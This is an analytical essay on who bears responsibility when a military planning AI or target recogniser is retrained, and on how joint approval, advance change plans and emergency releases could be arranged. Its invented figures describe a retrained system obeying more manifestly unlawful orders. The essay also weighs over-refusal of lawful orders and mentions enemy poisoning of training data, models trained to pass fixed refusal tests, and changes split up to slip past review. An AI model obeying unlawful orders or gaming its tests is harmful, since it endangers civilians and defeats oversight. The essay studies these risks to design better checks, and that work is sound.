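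If the department has kept the old version of the system, investigators can test whether retraining made the difference by giving the old version the same order a hundred times and counting the refusals. They could never do this with a staff officer. The invented figures for Change B give a rough average. Compliance with orders the system flagged as possibly unlawful rose from 40% to 80%. If the system still accepts everything it accepted before, retraining made the difference in half of the flagged orders it now complies with. For manifestly unlawful orders, compliance rose from 1% to 10%, so retraining made the difference in nine out of ten of those it now complies with. The test doesn't settle who caused the deaths, because the staff might still have written the plan by hand after a refusal.

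Investigators also need to know which version was running. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, proposes that units log every strike that AI recommended, including the model, its confidence score and how staff verified the target.

### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, but Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility. He would ask whether each official's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses the official.

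One common excuse is that someone else would have done the same thing. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that if this excuse clears one official, it also clears each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Joint approval hardly needs this adjustment, because all three approvers had to consent and so none of them can say that Change B would have gone ahead anyway. If the rule had required only two of the three signatures and all three had signed, each approver could truthfully say so.

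Ignorance is a more plausible excuse. The official can say she relied on the lawyer to spot unlawful behaviour, and the lawyer can say he relied on the testers. Each may have checked less because the others were checking too. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. To be held responsible, an executive doesn't need to have foreseen the particular blunder, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. By 2026 researchers had published enough about the side effects of narrow training that ignorance would be a poor excuse for an approver who never asked about them, though it would be a good one for an approver who asked and received an honest report that missed the fault.

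An approver who feared dismissal might claim to have had no choice. Thompson argues that officials who say this usually mean they disliked their options, so an investigator should establish which options were realistic. A written objection was probably one of them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he is more lenient towards junior staff and would judge them by what an average official could have accomplished.

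I think Thompson is right about deliberate wrongdoing.

In Thompson's view, if all three signatories knew that the new version would help with crimes, each is as much to blame as if they had decided alone, because blame is not a fixed sum to be divided among them. This view is harder to apply when the harm results from several small errors. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as they fairly can, the harm may exceed the sum of the individual faults. He suggests describing the outcome more narrowly. Investigators may be able to establish who left the refusal rates off the approval form, even if there is no good answer to who killed 30 people.

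The faults can be very small. On 28 February 2026, two US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described an accumulation of minor decisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). An analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The command's civilian-harm team, which had shrunk from ten people to one, did not review the site. Some staff expected Maven, the targeting software, to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

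So some staff relied on the software to spot old data, while its supplier thought that was the government's job. The same could happen after Change B if staff have stopped looking for unlawful orders because they believe the planning system refuses them, and nobody tells them it now refuses fewer.

Many small faults also take a long time to investigate. A US official attributed part of the delay over Minab to failures that went back years and involved several layers, according to Zachary Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In September, before the Pentagon had released its report, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold their report until after the midterm elections at the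 earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon's report had apparently not appeared by early December.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops at the city's airport. A team in Qatar had studied video for eight hours and concluded that Ahmadi was helping plan another attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*.

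Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had taken part directly in the strike. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports that he found no violation of law and that the participants had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, for example, that the support teams could give the strike team extra context only through a chat program. Careful study of the video also showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the launch.

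The inspector general left discipline to the chain of command. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked the heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command to review the findings. Neither recommended punishing anyone, and Austin agreed (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*). His spokesman, John Kirby, said the strike resulted from a breakdown in process and execution, not from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership. The head of Ahmadi's aid group called the decision shocking. Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised it as part of a repeated failure to respond to civilian harm.

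The decision is defensible, because punishing people for honest mistakes made under pressure can teach others to hide theirs, and the participants had just told an investigator what they did. But the published findings do not identify who designed a process in which support teams could only type their doubts into a chat window. Thompson would hold responsible whoever had the knowledge and authority to change the design but did not. The review of discipline was also not very independent, because the strike team belonged to Central Command.

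Thompson makes a similar complaint about the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. One of its co-chairs said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson argues that, as a result, the commission gave a diagnosis such as "failure of imagination", from which a reformer can't tell which office to redesign. The inspector general's recommendations after Kabul were more specific. He wanted strike teams to include people whose job was to question the team's conclusions, so a later investigator would at least know who had that duty.

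### Command responsibility

The law can already punish superiors for crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if three conditions are met (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. The commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control.

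Civilian superiors face a narrower test of knowledge than military commanders. Under the provision quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* points out that a commander's duties under the law of war extend beyond criminal liability, so a commander can violate that law without committing a war crime.

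The United States has not joined the court, and it has applied different standards to enemy commanders and its own. In 1945 a US military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had killed civilians in the Philippines, and the Supreme Court let the sentence stand. In 1971 the Army tried Captain Ernest Medina, Calley's superior at My Lai. The judge told the panel that Medina was responsible for the killings only if he had actually known about them, and the panel acquitted him. Congress has since applied a "should have known" standard to enemy commanders who face military commissions. The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no equivalent article for American commanders, so prosecutors must charge them with taking part in the crime or with a lesser offence such as dereliction of duty.

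These rules are a poor fit for someone who approved Change B six months before the strike. The approver may never have had authority over the headquarters that used the system. A test sheet showing that the system obeys 10% of manifestly unlawful orders is evidence that crimes have become more likely, but not that any particular unit is about to commit one. The approver may also have moved to another job by the time of the strike and be unable to stop it. Finally, a person must have committed an underlying crime, because a planning system can't commit one. If the operator and the commander both made an honest mistake, there was no crime that a superior could be liable for failing to prevent.

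Command responsibility fits better after the first bad strike. Kwik imagines drones that kill civilians because the pattern on their traditional clothing, seen from a certain angle, misleads the software. Extensive tests had missed the fault, so he treats the deaths as a genuine accident. But several platoons report similar incidents, and he argues that the spirit of the law of war requires a force to do everything feasible to prevent a recurrence once it can know of the risk. An officer who receives those reports and can withdraw the software knows of the risk and can act to prevent a recurrence, and may also command the platoons. The doctrine therefore suits the person monitoring a retrained system better than the people who signed for it.

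### What each person could face after Change B

In the example, the note about the families was in the file. If the operator read it and realised the building held only civilians, a prosecutor could charge murder, and obeying orders would not be a defence. If the operator overlooked it, the likely charge is dereliction of duty, which covers neglect. A reprimand or the loss of a qualification is more likely than a trial. Punishing only the operator would be unfair if instructors had taught operators to rely on the system's refusals.

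The commander who approved the strike had a duty to verify the target, and under NSPM-11 commanders remain accountable when they use AI. The commander could face the same charges, and could be liable for the operator's crime if he or she knowingly let it happen. The commander's likely defence, described in the article on The Cove, is having had 90 seconds to judge a recommendation from a system that the commander "neither built nor reviewed". That defence is much weaker if the commander also signed Change B and saw the new refusal rates. A different commander who signed the change would probably face only a claim of dereliction in reviewing it.

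The lawyer commanded nobody, so command responsibility doesn't apply. To convict the lawyer as an accomplice, a prosecutor would have to prove that the lawyer knowingly helped commit a crime, but an opinion on a class of future orders is only remotely connected to any one strike. Certifying the test orders without reading them could be dereliction of duty. The service's Judge Advocate General or a state bar could also suspend the lawyer from practice.

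The civilian official is generally outside the military code and so can't be charged with dereliction under it. The federal War Crimes Act applies to civilians, but its provisions on killing generally require intent and do not cover collateral damage. The President can dismiss the official, and Congress can demand an explanation. The official has the most authority over Change B but would face the least legal risk, while the operator, who had no say in it, would face the most.

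### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody in the example deserves blame for the deaths. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and Robert Sparrow (2007) gave the best-known argument for it in *Killer Robots*, an article on weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers cannot predict everything the weapon will do, and may have warned users that it could err. It would be unfair to blame the commander for a choice he did not control. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

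In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) rejects the claim about control, arguing that commanders can have enough control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm to be morally responsible for that harm. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design. On their view, whoever approves a retrained system matters a great deal, because the approver helps decide how much risk civilians will bear.

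Legal scholars have asked whether such people could be criminally liable. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack's *Mind the Gap* (2014) considers the liability of developers. One obstacle is that a war crime needs a connection to an armed conflict, and development often finishes before any conflict starts. Approving Change B during a war would partly remove that obstacle. Marta Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021) examines the mental element, where a lot depends on whether the war crime of attacking civilians covers people who knowingly accept a risk of hitting them or only those who intend to. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes that states should pay for serious violations even when no individual is criminally liable. That would help victims but give an individual approver little extra reason to be careful.

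Whether a signature closes the gap depends on what the signatory saw. In the invented figures, the retrained system obeys about six manifestly unlawful orders a year, up from 0.6. Approvers who saw those numbers on the form could not have predicted which unlawful orders the system would obey, but they knowingly accepted that it would obey some, and it is fair to ask them to defend that choice. If they saw only that the change "reduces unnecessary refusals", their signatures would mostly record who was present. They could still deserve blame for failing to ask for the rates.

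If no reasonable test could have revealed the fault, nobody deserves blame for it, however many people signed. The department could still hold a signatory accountable, as navies often remove a captain whose ship runs aground because of a junior officer's error. That practice gives captains a strong reason to supervise their crews, which they can do every day, but an approver who has changed jobs can no longer monitor the system.

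### Legal advice as a shield

A lawyer's signature can also protect everyone else who signs. On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, issued two memoranda on interrogation. John Yoo was the main drafter and Jay Bybee signed them. The first argued that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. The second advised the CIA that it could lawfully use ten techniques, including waterboarding, on a particular prisoner. In 2004 the department withdrew the first memorandum.

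Interrogators could then say that lawyers had approved their actions, and the lawyers could say that they had only given advice. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who acted in good faith within its legal guidance. The department's ethics office concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled it in 2010 and found only poor judgement. Prosecutors charged nobody for writing the memoranda or for following them.

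Congress put part of this protection into the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. The act gives US personnel a defence if they detained or interrogated suspected foreign terrorists using practices that the government had authorised and determined to be lawful. The defence applies only if they did not know the practices were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Courts should treat good-faith reliance on a lawyer's advice as one important factor in deciding what such a person would have known. In 2006 Congress extended the defence back to September 2001.

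The defence doesn't cover air strikes, so nobody could invoke it after Change B, but an official or commander accused of neglect would still point to the lawyer's signature. Some protection is fair because people without legal training ought to be able to rely on lawyers, and would have less reason to consult them if they couldn't. The protection becomes excessive when a lawyer approves a change as a whole. A lawyer who certifies only that the system refused 180 of 200 manifestly unlawful test orders has not told the official that the 20 failures are acceptable.

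### Three ways to locate blame

The simplest remedy is to make one named person the decider. The lawyer and the commander would advise, and the decider could not claim that someone else made the real decision. But this may assign blame in name only. Thompson notes that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically suffer few consequences, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else at fault. After Change B, a civilian decider could accept responsibility and keep the job, and investigators could stop looking into a lawyer who had misread the test orders.

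Each signer could instead answer a separate question. The tester would vouch for the refusal rates, the lawyer for the legal status of the test orders and the commander for the gain to the mission, while the official would accept the remaining risk to civilians. If one answer was careless, investigators would know whose it was. But harm can result from a combination of answers that were each correct. The philosophers Braham and van Hees call responsibility fragmented when people are responsible for different features of an outcome, and call it a void when nobody is responsible for the outcome at all. There would be a void if everyone answered their own question well but nobody asked whether staff had stopped reading the files because they trusted the system to refuse. A named decider could fill it by answering for whatever the separate questions leave out. This duty resembles the one Thompson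 proposes for overseers who monitor an organisation's structure.

Recorded dissent would show who raised a doubt and who dismissed it. How far it excuses the dissenter depends on whether they could have vetoed the change. An adviser who objected in writing and was overruled did what the role allowed. An approver with a veto who wrote down a doubt and signed anyway has left evidence that they knew of the risk, and may deserve more blame than a colleague who missed it. Approvers who understand this may stop writing down their doubts, or attach the same vague reservation to every change. Objections would be more useful to an investigator if dissenters had to name the suspected fault and the test that would confirm it.

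## Ways to arrange joint approval, and how fast each can run

The enemy keeps adapting while a change waits for signatures, so troops may die because a better version of their software has not yet been approved. The strength of this objection depends on how quickly an update loses its value and on how the approvers organise their work.

### How fast Ukraine changes its weapons

The shortest reported cycle is a few hours, described in a ground-robot manufacturer's column for 24 Канал, *Як українські бойові роботи удосконалюють просто на полі бою*. Soldiers needed a robot to pass under a bridge that evening, where it would lose contact with its operator. By then the engineers had written a first version of a function that let the robot drive that stretch by itself, and the soldiers used it on the mission. The company then improved the function and added it to the general version of its software,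 for both new robots and those already in service. The manufacturer says changes to hardware, safety systems and architecture need longer trials.

Most other figures are in weeks or months. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, concluded in summer 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months, according to David Axe's article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. RUSI's *Mass Precision Strike*, a British study from April 2024, estimates that drones need updates to their software, "behavioural logic", sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian manufacturer, makes up to 20 small changes a month and a major update about every six months, according to Dnes.bg's *Прекалената автоматизация може да се превърне в слабост на фронта*. Phachulia writes in *Innovation Under Fire* (2026) that wartime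 pressure has cut development cycles from years to "weeks or even days", but gives no data.

Target recognisers go out of date too. They need continuous new data from the battlefield because adversaries refine their evasion tactics, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukraine adds training data daily, according to a public defence ministry statement cited in UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* Ukrainian units may not receive retrained recognisers that often, and there seem to be no public figures on how often they do. Manufacturers and officials also have reasons to exaggerate their speed. But even the slowest of these cycles is much faster than the three or four years that Axe gives for American development.

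Axe also describes the harm that slow adaptation can do. In autumn 2025 Russian armoured vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones. These advances helped break the defences of the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras. Russia's average gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day in early December and had fallen to four by the end of the year. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, and fitting a camera is different from retraining a model, but Ukraine would probably have lost more ground and more people if its forces had waited another month for permission. Maria Berlinska, who heads Ukraine's Victory Drones project, told a Kyiv forum in September 2026 that "whoever is faster is more likely to stay alive", according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

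If an update would be useful for T days before the enemy finds a new trick, and approval takes t of those days, the force loses t/T of the benefit.

| Approval takes | Share lost if T is 14 days | Share lost if T is 42 days | Share lost if T is 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| 10 days | 71% | 24% | 11% |
| 30 days | 100% | 71% | 33% |

Whether the wait is worthwhile also depends on what the review prevents. Let q be the chance that a new version is harmful, d the chance that reviewers catch it, H the lives that a harmful version would cost and ℓ the lives lost per day of waiting. Waiting saves lives on balance if

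q · d · H > ℓ · t

In the earlier invented figures, 10% of changes were harmful and three independent reviewers caught 87.5% of them. If one life is lost for every two days of waiting, a ten-day review is worthwhile only if a harmful version would kill more than about 57 people, and a one-day review only if it would kill more than about six. When a change is not a response to enemy action, ℓ may be close to zero, so a long review is easy to justify.

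Signatures also account for only part of the delay. Engineers have to collect pictures, train the model, test it and distribute it. Even fast-moving forces still test, and the Ukrainian defence ministry's Iron Range, where manufacturers try out new equipment with military experts, ran more than 550 tests in its first year. An approver may need only an afternoon to read a file that has been waiting for nine days, and some arrangements waste much less time this way than others.

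### Three signatures on one question

The program office, the team that manages the system, sends the same file to the civilian official, the lawyer and the commander. The file contains the purpose of the change, test results comparing the old and new versions, and a digital fingerprint of the new weights so that nobody can substitute another version later. Each approver decides whether the new version may replace the one in use.

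If any of them says no, the old version stays in service. The engineers can revise the new version and resubmit it with the earlier objections attached. If the rule allows it, as the President's constitutional position may require, the Secretary can override an objection by giving written reasons. Approval covers only the version with that fingerprint and lapses if nobody has installed it within, say, 60 days.

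This is the simplest rule, and it makes all three people consider the whole change. But each may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Officials also tend to pass a file along in turn because nobody wants to sign first, so the total reading time is the sum of all three.

### Three certificates for separate questions

The program office can instead ask each approver to certify something different. The lawyer certifies that the test orders have the right legal labels and that the new version breaks no rule. The commander certifies that it helps the mission and that crews have trained with it. The civilian official certifies that the remaining risk to civilians is acceptable, given the error rates from the test office. The approvers can work at the same time, and the change takes effect once the program office has all three certificates.

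If a certificate is missing, the change stops and the engineers know what to fix. But more training could alter behaviour that the other two approvers have already accepted, so the test office would have to repeat the tests behind every certificate. If the results for the other two certificates have not changed, their approvers can renew them within hours.

The certificates can lapse separately. The lawyer's certificate would lapse when the rules of engagement change, the commander's when the system moves to another theatre, and the civilian's when the government's aims change or a neighbouring country enters the war. One of the three, or a fourth person, would still have to be responsible for problems that none of the certificates covers.

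### One decider with written advice

A civilian official can also decide alone after the lawyer and the commander each state in writing whether they agree. The program office sends the file to all three, and the two advisers have five days to reply. An adviser who dissents must name the suspected fault. The official then either drops the change or answers the dissent in writing and sends both documents to the Secretary. If the lawyer objects that the new version would break a particular law, the official could not approve it unless the general counsel reversed that opinion.

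The rule has to specify what happens if a legal adviser doesn't reply. If silence blocks the change, the adviser can veto it without giving a reason. If silence counts as agreement, a busy adviser will approve changes without reading them. The best solution is probably to pass the request to the adviser's deputy after five days and record who failed to answer.

A dissent can also determine when the approval lapses. If the commander predicts that the retrained recogniser will classify farms as tanks, the approval could expire once units record more than an agreed number of such errors. The decider could still overrule the commander, but would not have to remember to check the prediction later.

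### Approving a range of changes in advance

Medical regulators have a similar problem with AI. US manufacturers normally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a medical device. For software that looks for disease in scans, this could mean a new application after each substantial retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without applying again.

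Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as adapting the software to another type of scanner. A modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the test results a new version must achieve and how users will receive it. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer does not release a new version that fails its tests. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

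For Change A, which teaches a recogniser to identify tanks under tyres, the civilian official, the lawyer and the commander could sign a similar plan before the tyres appear. Its terms might be:

- Engineers may teach the recogniser new coverings on types of tank that are already approved targets.
- The training pictures must include harmless local objects that look similar.
- A tester from outside the unit must find that the recogniser reports fewer than 2% of harmless objects as tanks, and that it is no less accurate in any terrain from the original tests.
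- The unit must keep the previous version ready and report every mistaken attack.
- The plan lapses after 90 days, on a move to another theatre or after the first breach of a limit.

Once the enemy starts using tyres, the engineers retrain the recogniser and the tester checks the results against the limits in the plan. If the new version meets every limit, the unit installs it and notifies the three approvers. Any approver can suspend it by claiming that it falls outside the plan, and the dispute then goes to ordinary joint approval.

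The tests need not take long. If a recogniser makes no false reports on 149 independent pictures of harmless objects, the tester can be 95% confident that its false-report rate is below 2%, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.05. A computer can process the pictures in seconds, though finding 149 suitable pictures of silage heaps will take longer. Ukraine has made this preparation easier by opening the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies can train and test models on realistic battlefield data. Berlinska wants engineers to identify Russian developments six months to a year ahead, which would also help by giving approvers time to write plans for them.

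A plan has to limit the total change as well as each step. If each update may raise the false-report rate by half a percentage point, 20 updates in a month could take the rate from 2% to 12% without breaking the limit. The tester should therefore compare each version with the last one that the approvers examined themselves. Under a related rule in American medical device law, a company that seeks clearance because its product resembles an existing device must compare the product with the version of that device that existed before any changes were made under a plan.

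### Where the medical comparison fails

An enemy studies the weapons it faces and can change its appearance in response, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance when a hospital buys new software. The plan covers changes that the approvers could foresee, so the enemy has a strong reason to try something they couldn't. For example, it might respond to the update by unlawfully painting red crosses on its tanks. If the plan allowed "new coverings" in general, engineers could train the recogniser on those tanks, and the new version might start reporting real ambulances as tanks. The lawyer should exclude protected symbols from the plan in advance.

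The enemy can also attack the retraining. If it knows that a unit updates its recogniser within a day, it can park tyre-covered farm machinery among its own tanks so that the unit's engineers label the machinery as targets. Armed forces would therefore have to keep their update plans secret. The FDA, by contrast, wants users to know when a device has such a plan.

Mistakes are also harder to detect in war. A hospital can often check the software's reading of a scan against a biopsy, but a unit that destroys something behind enemy lines may never learn what it was. Its reports would therefore undercount mistaken attacks, and a plan meant to lapse after a breach might stay in effect despite one. Unlike the FDA, which doesn't make the devices it reviews, the Pentagon would be approving its own plans.

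These differences favour narrow plans that expire quickly. Advance approval can still be useful, because without it an update may arrive too late during a two-week cycle. The closest American military proposal is in the Lieber Institute article, which suggests that headquarters review a basic system and leave its modifications to theatre lawyers. An advance plan would go further by setting the test limits beforehand, with the consent of both the civilian official and the commander.

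### Releasing first and reviewing later

When a threat falls outside every plan, a theatre commander could declare an emergency, have the engineers run a short standard test and release the new version to the units facing the threat. The lawyer and the civilian official would receive the file at the same time and have seven days to confirm, restrict or withdraw the release. If either orders a withdrawal, the units restore the old version. They also restore it after 14 days unless all three have approved the new one.

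Under ordinary joint approval, a slow review keeps a commander waiting for a new version. If an emergency release expires automatically, a slow review would eventually take that version away, so the commander has a strong reason to send reviewers good evidence quickly. The Deputy Secretary's waiver of the senior review does not create this pressure, because the directive sets no time limit on the waiver.

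The expiry of an emergency change has to work in battle. A drone should change versions only between missions, and it should carry the expiry date in its own software in case jamming cuts it off from headquarters. Commanders may try to declare a new emergency every two weeks, so the rule should allow only one renewal and require a more senior officer to sign it.

Temporary versions can easily become permanent. The Ukrainian company added its bridge function to the general software after feedback from one mission and some further work. This was probably reasonable for a function that helps a robot drive. It would be much riskier for a recogniser, because a successful mission against tanks provides no evidence of how the recogniser would perform near farms that the unit never passed.

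### The Pentagon's deadlines for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that sets deadlines for reviewers of counter-drone weapons. It aims mainly to protect American bases and other domestic sites, and it doesn't specifically address retraining. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that approvers must treat delay as an operational risk. The department wants tested systems to receive an authority to operate, the permission to run on military networks, in days or weeks instead of months.

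Lawyers should generally complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The ten days therefore don't start while a program office is still looking for a missing test. Every approval step must have a named owner, a timetable and a route for escalation. An official who denies a request must send written reasons to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an approver has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Nothing in the release makes silence count as approval, so a lawyer who misses the deadline can still object.

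ExecutiveGov reports that approvers must also use existing test results and clearances from other services and agencies. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, they must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues. This is similar to emergency release, except that the tests are done first.

Sharing clearances saves a lot of time when two services buy identical equipment. With retrained models, a clearance should carry over only if the weights have the same fingerprint as the ones that were cleared.

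Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November, which instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal help across the Pentagon's drone programmes and help coordinate fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of the task force, which is responsible for getting the weapons into use quickly. A footnote gives the removal of that language as the reason for the new version, so the ten-day and 30-day limits presumably still apply. The Pentagon had not explained the change when Vincent's article appeared.

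### When only a refusal needs a reason

Under these rules, an official who says no has to sign an explanation and accept a record of the "risk of inaction". The press release mentions no equivalent explanation for saying yes. This difference could affect decisions even if every official is honest.

Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, D the damage it would then do and L the damage from blocking a sound change. Let k be the burden of refusing, as the official feels it, measured in the same units. The official refuses if

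p · D > (1 − p) · L + k

In the earlier example, a reviewer with a 25% threshold (equivalent to D = 3 and L = 1) put the chance of harm at about 36% and blocked the change. The same reviewer approves it if k is more than about 0.43, which means the burden of refusing matters to the reviewer about half as much as wrongly blocking a sound change. If all three approvers face the same burden, each may let the problem through.

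If approving a change takes as much explanation as refusing it, the two burdens cancel out and the threshold returns to 25%. Each approver could write one page whether they approve or refuse. A page in favour would list what the approver checked and explain why the best argument for refusing was not strong enough. This would add perhaps an hour to each review, and the page would help an investigator if the change later went wrong.

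The Pentagon has a reasonable case for treating refusals differently in this field. Previously an official could block a counter-drone weapon, or leave the request unanswered, while people on the base bore the risk. Requiring officials to give reasons for refusing may correct a bias towards refusal. The department also says that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. But for Change C, which makes a planning system follow a field commander over the defence secretary's standing directive, the person who wants the change should instead have to justify it.

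A fair record would include both denials and harmful incidents traced back to the approvals that allowed them. If the department reports only the denials, officials will learn to avoid denying changes.

### The three changes under each arrangement

The times in the next table are assumptions. Each is counted from when engineers finish training the new version to when units may install it. Tests take one day for Change A and seven for Changes B and C, because lawyers have to write or check the test orders. Each approver or adviser takes five days. In the three-signature arrangement they read the file in turn, and in the others they work at the same time. A single decider takes two more days after receiving the advice. The emergency test takes six hours.

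| Arrangement (assumed times) | Change A: recognise tanks under tyres | Change B: refuse fewer doubtful orders | Change C: follow the field commander over the Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three signatures on one question | 16 days; approval is likely but may come too late | 22 days; any approver can stop it | 22 days; the civilian should refuse |
| Three certificates for separate questions | 6 days; the commander vouches for the benefit and the civilian accepts the error rate | 12 days; the lawyer vouches for the test orders and the civilian accepts the refusal rates | 12 days; the lawyer should refuse unless the Secretary has agreed |
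| One decider with written advice | 8 days; a dissent can set a limit on mistaken attacks | 14 days; the decider must answer any dissent | 14 days; the decider should be the Secretary |
| Advance approval | 1 day if the new version meets the plan's limits | Outside any sensible plan; needs another route | Outside any sensible plan; needs another route |
| Emergency release | 6 hours; lapses after 14 days | 6 hours, with too little testing on unlawful orders | 6 hours; the commander would be releasing a change that adds to his own authority |

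For Change A, separate certificates take ten days less than three signatures in turn, only because the same three approvers work at the same time. If the three signatories also read the file at the same time, they would finish in six days too. A force worried about speed should change the order of work before it removes an approver.

How much the remaining delay matters depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. If the tyre trick lasts 14 days, a 16-day approval comes too late, a six-day approval leaves eight useful days, and advance approval leaves 13. If the trick lasts 90 days, even the 16-day process preserves more than four fifths of the benefit. The case for advance approval is therefore strongest at the fast end of Bendett's range.

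Change A also suits advance approval because the approvers can state most of their conditions beforehand. The civilian can set a limit on mistaken attacks, the lawyer can exclude protected symbols, and the commander can say which tanks matter. A tester can then measure whether the new version meets those conditions, so nobody has to make a new political judgement at short notice.

Such limits are much harder to write for Change B, because people disagree about which orders are doubtful and how many the system should refuse. Enemy action also doesn't usually determine how quickly Change B is needed. In the invented figures used earlier, waiting 22 days for Change B means about 20 more refusals of lawful or doubtful orders, and one of those refusals might delay an evacuation. But in an urgent case, staff can write the plan themselves or ask a lawyer to review the order, without changing how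 the system treats every similar order.

Change C has an even simpler substitute. If the field commander needs to strike near the dam, the Secretary can relax the directive by telephone. Retraining would instead let the commander decide in every future conflict between them. Requiring full joint approval, with the final decision reserved for the Secretary, has very little downside here.

### When a routine change alters refusals

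This division is weak because it sorts changes by their purpose, and retraining can also have side effects. Suppose the recogniser and the planning system are parts of one general model that handles both images and text. Training it on pictures of tyres might make the planning system refuse fewer unlawful orders. Under this plan, the update would still pass in a day because its description mentions only tanks.

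People can also exploit the division. An official who wants Change B can describe it as "improving responsiveness" or split it into ten small updates that each look routine. The program office should therefore not choose the route for its own changes. An independent tester could choose it, based on both what the new version does and what the engineers say it is for.

Running the recogniser and the planner as separate models would reduce the problem, because training one would not change the other's weights. But if the recogniser reports a silage heap as a tank, the planner will still treat an order to strike the farm as routine and comply, even though its own disposition has not changed. Tests should therefore cover the two systems working together.

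Every new version, however routine it seems, could also take the same refusal test. Suppose the tester gives it 200 manifestly unlawful orders and sends it to full joint approval if it obeys more than six. If the version's true rate of obeying such orders is still 1%, like the old version's, the test raises a false alarm less than once in 200 times. If the rate has risen to 10%, the test almost never misses the change. But if the rate has only doubled to 2%, the version passes about 89% of the time. Testers can detect smaller changes by using more orders, and they should add new ones regularly so that engineers can't train a model to pass on orders they have already seen.

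Random checks would catch some of what the fixed test misses. The tester could pick one in ten routine updates for full review after release. If someone split Change B into ten updates, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them was reviewed. The reviewers would need to compare each selected update with the last version that all three approvers examined, because the difference from the previous week's version might be too small to notice.
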